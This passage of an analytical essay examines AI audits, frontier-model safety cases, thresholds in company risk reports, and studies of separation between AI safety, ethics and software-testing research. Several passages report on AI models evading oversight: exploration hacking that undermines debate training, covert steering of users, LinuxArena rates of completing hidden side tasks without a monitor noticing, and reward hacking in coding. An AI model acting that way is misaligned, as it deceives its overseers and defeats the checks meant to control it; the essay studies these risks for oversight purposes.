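Raji and colleagues illustrate the framework with two fictional clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors find that it could exclude people with autism or from cultures with different habits of smiling, so they suggest training the model on more varied data and leaving the automatic trigger off until the user agrees to it. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the audit might delay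 or even end the project.

Khlaaf's objection applies only partly to this use of FMEA, because the auditors study the social setting and how people will use the system as well as checking its parts. But they estimate the likelihood of a failure from adversarial tests, which look for failures on purpose and cannot show how often one will occur in ordinary use. The framework also does not specify how equal the results for different groups must be. An audit can inform a decision to abandon a product, but the auditors work for the company and present their findings to its leaders. Raji and colleagues recognise that such an audit could become a way to manage the company's reputation.

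### Safety cases for frontier models

Safety cases are hard to write for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because these models have no single use. Britain's AI Security Institute has used safety cases mainly to plan research. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) describes how his team there starts with the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, then works out what would have to be true for that claim to hold.

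A safety case built on debate relies on the claim that honesty is the winning strategy for both debaters, which researchers might prove mathematically. It also relies on the claim that training has produced debaters who follow that strategy. The second claim could be false if a model avoided trying behaviour that training would reinforce, which alignment researchers call exploration hacking. A model could also give thousands of answers that are each reasonable but together steer its users away from some line of research. Pfau says researchers are still far from the guarantees they would need, so this safety case cannot yet justify a release, but the institute can use it to decide which research to fund.

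Google DeepMind (2025) made safety cases part of its release decisions. The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, its developers write a safety case to show that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic called its trial document on sabotage by its models a "risk report" because it was not claiming to have reached a level of risk set in advance. In February 2026 it published the first full report under its current policy, covering several kinds of catastrophe. Despite the name, the August 2026 report is built much like a safety case, with numbered claims that later system cards update. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, restates Anthropic's argument about misalignment as a sum of risks, each the product of three probabilities. Writing the argument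 this way revealed a term that Anthropic had not discussed.

The most important claim, according to the post, is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". One test of this, LinuxArena, measures how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it answered without reasoning and 13.9% when it reasoned first. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against the weaker monitor used then. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker than before, but its update gives no success rate at which it would abandon it.

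Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about the next system card, published in November. He agrees that the new model falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what result would have crossed it. Even a numerical threshold may be open to dispute. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of its progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated the speedup at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed.

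Companies can also change their thresholds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may meet the old threshold but not the new one. A company can have good reasons to improve a definition, but reviewers will find it harder to hold the company to that definition if it changes as models approach the limit.

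### What the law requires

Anthropic names two sets of rules that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the market, and give the report to the EU's AI Office.

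Neither the EU AI Act nor New York City's bias-audit rule for hiring tools requires an official to approve a system's documents before release. The AI Act does let the European Commission make a company restrict or withdraw a model later if the Commission finds a serious risk. New York City's rule sets no passing score, so an employer may have to publish a poor result but can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

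*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) adapts model cards to the EU's plans for certifying AI systems, and moves the information about data into a separate card. Certification would considerably change the original purpose of model cards, which was to inform customers, because their authors would also have to satisfy an examiner.

### Who can reject the document

Britain does not allow an offshore oil platform to operate until a regulator has accepted the safety case written by its operator. Frontier AI companies also write their own safety cases, in much the same form, but outsiders have little power to reject them.

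Google DeepMind makes a model generally available only if an internal corporate governance body reviews the safety case and approves. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a section on governance. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

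Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review when The Next Web examined the August report.

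METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, the reviewers objected to a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas an offshore regulator with the same opinion could keep the platform closed.

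According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of risk. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. That may be true, but it is also a reason to give the power to refuse a release to someone who can apply it to every company.

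Software engineers have a more developed idea of independence. Sion and April draw on IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, which separates technical, managerial and financial independence. For an AI company, this means that reviewers should form their own view of the evidence, be protected from dismissal by the developer, and not profit from a release. Even technical independence is hard to achieve. For the September system card, METR had ten working days to test Mythos 5.1 and relied heavily on Anthropic for benchmark scores, answers to questions and an interview.

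Sion and April also want a person to approve the list of claims and the evidence each one needs before anybody writes the program, so that the builder cannot adjust the claims to fit the results. Their illustrative report gives the verdict "BLOCK" because the program broke a requirement by recording two transactions when the tester retried a payment that had timed out. The report also lists what the reviewers could not check. The verdict is only a recommendation, so the person in charge could still release the program.

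## How separate the communities are

Most of the evidence of separation so far comes from individual cases, such as alignment researchers crediting a method to the wrong paper. Two pairs of researchers have looked for separation across thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' topics and how often they discuss the other field. Both pairs measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, without including software-engineering conferences.

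### Labelling papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing. The others are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The researchers wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and a list of 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, selecting papers by keyword alone gave false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. A language model therefore read the title and abstract of every paper with a keyword and rejected those mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

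The keywords then determined each paper's label. If a paper matches $s$ safety keywords and $e$ ethics keywords, its score is

$$\frac{s}{s+e}.$$

A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Each author also gets a score, calculated the same way from all their papers.

These labels fit the communities only roughly. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper about testing software for algorithmic bias would count as mixed. A third of the papers came from language-processing conferences, and only 21% came from FAccT and AIES together. At the language-processing conferences, someone who builds hate-speech detectors counts as an ethics researcher even if they have never attended FAccT.

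### Homophily in a network of six people

In a co-authorship network, a link joins two people who have written a paper together, and homophily is the share of links that join people in the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety and have all written papers with each other, which makes three links. Dev, Esi and Finn work on ethics and have done the same. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. Six of the seven links are within a group, so homophily is 86%. Random links would give 40% on average, because six of the 15 possible pairs are within a group.

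Roytburg and Miller kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that 83.1% of links joined two authors in the same field. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% joined two safety authors, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2% joined two ethics authors. These percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 were within safety, 36 were within ethics and 17 crossed between the fields. If the same authors had kept their numbers of links but chosen partners at random, about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed within a field. The large difference between 51 and 83 is the best evidence in the study that the two fields are separate.

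### What happened to the mixed authors

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". That description cannot be right, because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed.

The joint paper by Chloe and Dev shows why. It must contain at least one keyword to be in the collection. A safety keyword would add some safety to Dev's score, and an ethics keyword would add some ethics to Chloe's, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a link. Homophily would therefore have been 100% if Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors. Their three percentages also fit a count with only two groups, to the first decimal place. They must have assigned each mixed author to one side, though they do not explain how. Every link between the fields then involves at least one mixed author, and many links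 within a field probably do too. Half the people in the network are mixed authors, and the count hides them by using the simple binary that Bristow and colleagues criticise.

An author's label also depends partly on the collaborations it is meant to describe. Suppose a software tester who normally publishes at ICSE writes two papers about bias with two ethics researchers for FAccT. The collection doesn't include ICSE, so she counts as an ethics researcher, and her work across fields is recorded as links within ethics. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but this doesn't correct the problem, because shuffling removes the similarity that co-authors' labels get from the keywords of their joint papers. A better test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

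A few large projects can also shift the total, because a paper with two authors makes one link and a paper with ten makes 45. Veldt, Benson and Kleinberg (2023, *Science Advances*) point out that researchers have traditionally measured homophily between pairs, although people often interact in groups.

Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers with a shared author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper connected it to another safety paper. People who write about safety therefore write about ethics fairly often, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the literature as "deeply insular".

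### Five steps apart

A network also shows how many steps separate people in different fields. Ana can reach Esi in three steps, through Chloe and Dev. In the real network, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. An appendix to the original version of their paper also gives the figures for pairs within each field.

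| Within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. The average for pairs within a field, 19.3%, is higher than the figure for mixed pairs only because safety authors are so well connected to each other. At seven steps, the difference is one point and no longer statistically significant. The version Roytburg and Miller published in the IASEAI conference proceedings in July 2026 keeps the comparison with 21.5% but leaves out the appendix.

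The 21.5% is also hard to explain. Shuffled labels should give about the average for all pairs in the network, which is about 18% based on the table if the two groups are similar in size. Perhaps the shuffle included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and links, while the real count left them out. If so, much of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% would come from this inconsistency, and the real shortfall would be one or two points.

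### Are the bridges fragile?

Every path between safety and ethics in the six-person network runs through Chloe and Dev, so if either of them left, the two sides would lose contact. Roytburg and Miller argue that the real fields depend on a few people in much the same way. They found the shortest path between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these paths ran through the best-connected authors. They repeated this in two kinds of comparison network, one with the labels shuffled and the other with the links rewired at random but each author's number of links unchanged.

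| Share of paths between the fields | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| … after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| … after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| … after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 88.1% sounds alarming until one compares it with the 86.4% for shuffled labels. Prolific authors lie on most of the short paths in this network, whichever field each author belongs to. (The abstract attributes the figure to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.)

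Removing the best-connected authors doesn't show that the real network is unusually fragile. The top 1% is only about 46 people, so none of their paths survive when the researchers remove the top 100 authors, and the same happens in both comparison networks. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls much faster in the real network, but this isn't true of their figures for the top 5%. After 200 removals, the share of paths that run through the top 5% has fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. This share is also a poor measure of fragility, because it depends on who is on the remaining paths and not on how many pairs have lost contact.

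Homophily, the share of links that stay within one field, is better evidence that a few people matter a great deal. It rose from 83.1% to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network. Those authors therefore had more than their share of the links between the fields. Even without them, roughly one link in eleven still crossed from one field to the other.

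### Shared problems, different questions

Because people can work on the same problem without writing a paper together, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,555 papers. They counted all 1,775 papers published at FAccT and AIES since 2018 as ethics, including any alignment papers at AIES. Safety has no conference of its own, so they combined an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. Roytburg and Miller had left out preprints.

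One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts in random order and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Several problems appeared in both fields, but the papers addressed different questions about them.

| Problem | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained decisions | Can the people affected understand the explanation and act on it? | Can developers use the inside of the model to monitor and control it? |
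| Poor benchmarks | Do the measures capture fair outcomes? | Do the measures capture capability, robustness and misuse? |
| Data that change over time | Does the model stay fair? | Does the model keep working? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Did anybody consent, and who owns the material? | What has the model memorised? |

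Other problems were covered almost entirely by one field. Ethics papers covered the algorithmic management of workers, environmental inequality and automated decisions that people cannot appeal. Safety papers covered AI agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. The fields also use different remedies. Ethics researchers often involve the people concerned in designing a system, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning, a method Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers. Both fields work a lot on learning what people value and getting systems to follow it, which is perhaps the most obvious subject for a joint project.

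To see whether the fields were converging, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model turn each paper's title and abstract into a vector, $a$ or $b$. The similarity of two papers is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over the years. Most of this change came from safety papers moving closer to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards the average safety paper in the same way.

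The rising similarity between the two fields' papers could mean that safety researchers have taken up ethical questions, but it could also have other causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Both fields have also turned to language models since 2022, so two papers about chatbots will look similar even if their authors have never read each other's work. Rising similarity is therefore compatible with the high homophily that Roytburg and Miller found.

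### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways researchers can deal with the tensions between the fields. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the subject. In compartmentalised coexistence, they are polite to each other but keep their work separate. For example, a conference might put a panel on hiring bias in one room and a panel on deceptive models in the next, with no discussion of how the two problems are related. In critical bridging, researchers state their disagreements openly and still look for work they can do together.

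In the latest version of the study, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the full text of 3,536 ethics and safety papers. One score, from 1 to 4, measured how directly a paper discussed the other field, and a second measured how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the rest, 72 were classed as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Confrontation was more common among ethics papers, while coexistence and bridging were both more common among safety papers.

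Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions, but the scores behind the 95.4% figure can only show that a paper doesn't discuss them. Someone measuring a face classifier's error rates has no particular reason to mention AI takeover, so leaving it out is hardly a refusal. A paper that uses a technique from the other field purely as a method also gets only 2 out of 4 for integration, so much of the exchange of ideas between fairness and interpretability research would barely count. The figure does show that explicit argument between the fields is rare in research papers, despite the public quarrel over the pause letter. Confrontation, the mode that got the most press coverage, accounts for fewer than one paper in a hundred.

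### What researchers say about working together

Neither study asked researchers why they stay in their own fields. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them. They wanted to know why so few researchers in either field collect data from people (such as through interviews or experiments) when the work is meant to prevent harm to people. They grouped the respondents by approach into technical (32), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) and normative (10, mostly philosophical work).

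Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did. Compared with sociotechnical researchers, they also rated studies with human participants as less useful relative to other methods. But all the groups said they wanted to do more of these studies. The biggest obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of money. One interviewee said a typical computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had given up a planned experiment that would have cost $300,000.

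Some obstacles had more to do with status. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with people because colleagues might "think I am just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student described slipping social questions into a thesis that had to look like ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser. Others did not know whom to approach in the other field. One interviewee said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". These accounts suggest that separate training and different ideas of good evidence keep people apart even when they agree about the problem.

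Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of IASEAI, an association meant to bring safety and ethics together. Its attendees are probably more interested in other disciplines than most researchers are, so the survey may understate the separation. Even among them, a governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought that year's attempts to bridge the communities had been superficial.

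### The missing measurement of software testing

No comparable study seems to exist for software testing. The closest work counts papers by venue. Soremekun and colleagues found that the 164 papers on software fairness in their sample came from 64 venues in eight fields. Software-engineering and data-centred venues published 48% of them, and leading AI venues published 14.1%. Several fields therefore study the subject, but these counts don't measure whether researchers in one field read or work with those in another.

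*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2022 survey, gives slightly better evidence because it also looks at citations. It found far more papers on reducing bias at AI venues (139) than at fairness or software-engineering venues. But papers at fairness and software-engineering venues often had more citations on average, so other researchers were evidently reading them. The survey does not distinguish between citations from inside and outside a field.

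*Fairness Across Fields* (2026) compares the ideas in 45 software-engineering papers on fairness with work from the human sciences. About half of the software-engineering papers concentrate on AI decisions and on formal measures of fairness, which compare results between groups but do not necessarily address the causes of discrimination. This matches the difference in outlook between testers and fairness researchers. However, the review does not count links between fields, and two fields can differ in outlook while remaining in regular contact.

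The claim that all three communities are separate rests on individual cases and reference lists. For example, some recent work on reward hacking cites none of the earlier studies of program repair. Such cases show that particular researchers missed particular work, but other recent papers do cite the repair studies, and nobody can say which is typical without a count.

Roytburg and Miller could fairly easily add software testing to their co-author network, because they took their machine-learning papers from dblp, which also lists the proceedings of software-engineering conferences such as ICSE, FSE and ISSTA. They would need a third list of keywords, because their current lists would class a paper about testing as safety. They would also need to count citations. Fluri and colleagues built on Maria Christakis's software-testing research but didn't write their paper with her, so a co-author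 network would show no link between them.

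## Whether separation slowed progress

If separation slowed progress, then some useful result would have arrived sooner with more contact between the communities. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but publication dates limit how long any delay could have been.

### The longest possible delay

Suppose one field publishes a method in year $p$. Researchers in another field first need it in year $n$ and start using it in year $u$, whether they borrow it or invent it again. Separation can have delayed them by at most

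$$u-\max(p,n)$$

years. If the method came out in 2015 and the second field needed it from 2024 and used it in 2026, the longest possible delay is two years, although the publications are eleven years apart. The true figure may be lower, because new methods take time to spread even among people who attend the same conferences.

Separation may delay progress. It may also lead researchers to repeat work others have done, or to leave a problem alone because researchers in each field think it belongs to another.

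### Repeated work

Activation patching is a good example of repeated work, since alignment researchers credited it to a paper that appeared two years after the method was first used on neural networks. Anyone who developed it again spent time on a problem that was already solved. By the formula above, they could have had the method at most two years earlier.

Reinventing techniques may be worth the effort, because finding out what other fields know also takes time. *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities* (Smaldino and O'Connor, 2022) cites studies in which researchers found it hard to keep up with several fields at once, and interdisciplinary work led to fewer publications and less success in winning grants. Someone who can rebuild a technique in a week might lose more by spending a month in an unfamiliar literature. Independent reinvention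 also provides some evidence that the technique works.

This defence is weaker for knowledge about how a method fails. Fairness researchers learned in 2019 that removing a gender direction from word vectors could hide a bias without getting rid of it. Someone who reinvented the method would not necessarily learn this, and might trust the edited model for years.

### Methods that arrive late

Program repair looks like the best example of a method passing late from one field to another. In 2015, software testers used a second test suite to measure overfitting, eleven years before the SpecBench benchmark did the same for coding agents.

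However, most of those eleven years cannot count as delay, because reward hacking in code became a pressing problem only once developers trained language models at scale by rewarding programs that passed tests. A study of coding agents was already using held-out tests in 2025. Alignment researchers could also take the idea of held-out tests from machine learning instead of software testing.

A more specific lesson from the repair studies was that a benchmark's own tests may be too weak to distinguish a patch that repairs code from one that just deletes it. Developers who knew this might have checked their tests before using them as a reward, and kept wrong repairs out of their training data. If separation caused a harmful delay, it more likely involved this lesson than the second test suite, but nobody has shown that the wrong repairs made a trained model worse.

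### Problems that no field takes on

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that separate research agendas can let important issues "fall through the cracks" because they lie where two fields meet. One such issue may be discrimination that starts outside the learned model, for example in a database that loses the applications of people who have changed their name. Software engineers had warned of such bias, but fairness testers concentrated on the model. Fairness researchers often audited the finished product from outside, and alignment researchers mostly studied the model.

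A problem may also be neglected because it is difficult or unrewarding. Testers wanted clean comparisons between their tools, and talking to fairness researchers would not have changed that. The SMACTR audit framework is some evidence that contact between fields helps. Its users could have found a fault in the database because the framework combined engineers' hazard analysis with a study of the product's social setting.

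Contact between the fields would also leave some disagreements unresolved. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between linking communities, reconciling their moral outlooks and finding problems they share, and they argue only for working on shared problems. An employer and a fairness researcher could agree on every definition and measurement but still disagree about how many parents a hiring model may exclude. Shared terms would make it easier to see what they disagree about, but the remaining disagreement would not be a delay in research.

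### A bad method and the outsiders who opposed it

Sports science is a much clearer case of harmful separation than any of these. Smaldino and O'Connor describe magnitude-based inference, a statistical method that two sports scientists introduced in 2006 and distributed as spreadsheets, so people could use it without understanding it. The method often finds effects that are not there, which made it attractive to researchers who had small samples and needed to publish. One widely cited paper used it to claim that rolling on a foam cylinder reduces muscle soreness and improves jumping.

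Statisticians had objected to the method by 2008, but hundreds of papers used it anyway. When its inventors submitted a paper defending it to a leading journal, the statisticians who reviewed the paper rejected it. Another journal sent the paper to sports scientists, who accepted it. The first journal eventually banned the method, but articles using variations of it were still appearing in 2022.

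The dates fit the test for delay well because better methods existed from the start, sports scientists needed them immediately, and the field began to change when statisticians reviewed its papers and worked with its researchers.

Smaldino and O'Connor built two models to explain such cases. In the first, scientists copy whichever methods get published, and reviewers decide what to publish. A poor method can survive indefinitely if the reviewers cannot judge methods or favour their own. In the second model, the better method is more likely to take over if outsiders sometimes review the work or if scientists sometimes copy successful people in another field.

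Alignment researchers who publish on forums for readers who share their methods face the risk described in the first model. Critics of research on scheming have warned of a similar risk. But no study has yet identified a method that alignment researchers kept using for years after another field had shown it was worthless.

### How missing a result can help

Contact can also spread mistakes. The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* demonstrates this with an example of four medical researchers, A to D, who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, and they learn nothing about the new one by using the old one again. Each researcher uses whichever treatment they think is probably better.

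| Researcher | Probability that the new treatment is better | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

At first, only C and D try the new treatment. It is better than the old one, but both happen to get a discouraging result. Everybody agrees that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The two results lower D's odds from 0.66/0.34, or 1.94, to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. All four researchers now prefer the old treatment, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

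The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If D had not heard about C's result, her probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, comparing a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results, with a cycle, where researchers form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results. In 10,000 runs for each group size, the cycle settled on the better treatment more often than the complete network, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable.

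Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a real example. An influential study in 1954 persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they settled on acid as the cause of ulcers. Two researchers overturned this view in the 1980s by showing that bacteria were responsible. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria.

This argument supports having few links between researchers, but not having none. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had just enough links to keep everybody connected. Removing any link would split such a network in two, and a group that discovered the better treatment could never tell the other.

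Links within each community also matter, because Zollman's networks did better when a researcher's contacts were not in contact with each other. Alignment researchers' contacts often do know each other, since many in the field live near each other, work together and share funders. This has practical advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take on somebody he already knows. But the same article reports that research gathers around a few clusters instead of "spreading bets widely". Zollman's model suggests that errors would spread quickly through a community with many internal contacts and few external ones, and that corrections would be slow to reach it.

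### When the problem is easy

The advantage of sparse networks is quite limited. In Zollman's main simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated the simulations with other values. With ten researchers and a success rate of 51% for the new treatment, the cycle reached the right answer less than two percentage points more often than the complete network, and at 52.5% the difference disappeared.

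Larger groups also benefited less from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, researchers reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs in the complete network and 100% in the cycle. The complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977. Sparse networks helped noticeably only when the two treatments were hard to tell apart, there were few researchers and each round produced little data.

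Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that researchers can avoid giving up on a method too early while still using each other's data. Some can keep testing an unpopular method, or the field can demand more evidence before abandoning one. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that the value of diversity depends on how hard the problem is. He cites experiments in which groups sometimes solved problems better when members had less information about each other's attempts, but he warns that some ways of preserving diversity slow learning and can leave a community polarised.

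Some problems in AI research look easy in this sense. The 2015 repair study could detect overfitting in students' short programs by running a second set of tests, so keeping that result from other fields had no obvious benefit. Finding out which of two training methods makes a model more honest is much harder, because a dishonest model may recognise the test, and both methods may then get the same score. Work of this kind is probably where separate groups that persist with different approaches help most, if they help any AI research.

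However, the model only partly fits the three communities. The researchers in it compare two answers to one question, whereas a fairness audit and a test for deception address different questions. The model is more relevant to problems the communities share, such as how to check a language model that judges other models.

Researchers can also separate on purpose for a limited time. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams each make an image of a black hole from the same data. The teams used different methods and worked in isolation until they were ready to compare images. The similarity of the images was stronger evidence because no team could have picked up another's mistakes. Groups that test a model for a hidden tendency could do the same if they compared their results at the end.

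### Jargon and unusual combinations

If separation causes delay, unfamiliar vocabulary is a likely reason. *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers* (Martínez and Mammola, 2021) examined 21,486 articles about caves, which researchers from many disciplines study. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations.

The pattern is less simple across science as a whole. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12 million abstracts and counted two kinds of jargon: words that are rare outside a field, and common words that have a special meaning within it. For example, "bias" can mean a skewed estimate in statistics and an applied voltage in optoelectronics. In computer science, abstracts with more of the rare words had fewer citations, but those with more of the special meanings had more.

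Lucy and colleagues also measured how widely an abstract's citations were spread across fields. Rare words were associated with a narrower spread in all 19 broad fields they studied, and special meanings were in 13, including computer science. Special meanings could be a particular problem for the three communities, because readers can look up an unknown term but may not notice that an author means something different by "safety" or "bias".

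These findings are correlations. A very specialised paper may need more jargon and interest fewer outsiders, in which case plainer words would not widen its readership. A missing citation also doesn't prove that anybody needed the uncited work.

Research that joins distant fields is sometimes unusually successful. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) describes how researchers measure how unusual a combination is by scoring how typical it is for a paper's sources to appear together. *Discovery by Dreaming* (2026), a paper about artificial memory, summarises earlier findings that surprising and influential combinations come mainly from researchers who move in from distant disciplines. The use of concept erasure to study what language models rely on fits this pattern, since the method grew out of work on gender bias in word vectors.

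Success stories can make work that draws on distant fields look safer than it is. Smaldino and O'Connor cite a study of more than 600,000 publications in which papers with unusual combinations of sources were often among the most cited, but tended to appear in less prestigious journals. The findings about outsiders are also better evidence for helping individuals move between fields than for merging the fields, because people can bring in a distant idea only if distant fields exist.

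### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many critics of alignment research worry more about competition for attention than about missed methods. They argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. The essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

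Bristow and colleagues recommended testing disputed claims of this kind where possible, and the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

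Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the critics are right, headlines about extinction should lower the ratings for immediate harms.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
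| Their likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and asked each person to rate every outcome instead of one from each category.

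The headlines about existential catastrophe did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause one, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. But participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about discrimination or job losses. It is little evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. It also cannot show what happens to money or policy, because a person can worry more about two things at once, but a regulator with 20 staff cannot assign all of them to both. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying only that debate about distant risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

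Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025 but kept risks from the models themselves. Concern about alignment may have distracted from fairness, or the government may have had other reasons, such as a change in its political priorities. Funding is just as hard to interpret. Coefficient Giving's grants for work on transformative AI took money from fairness research only if the donors would otherwise have spent some of it there.

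### Evidence that could settle the question

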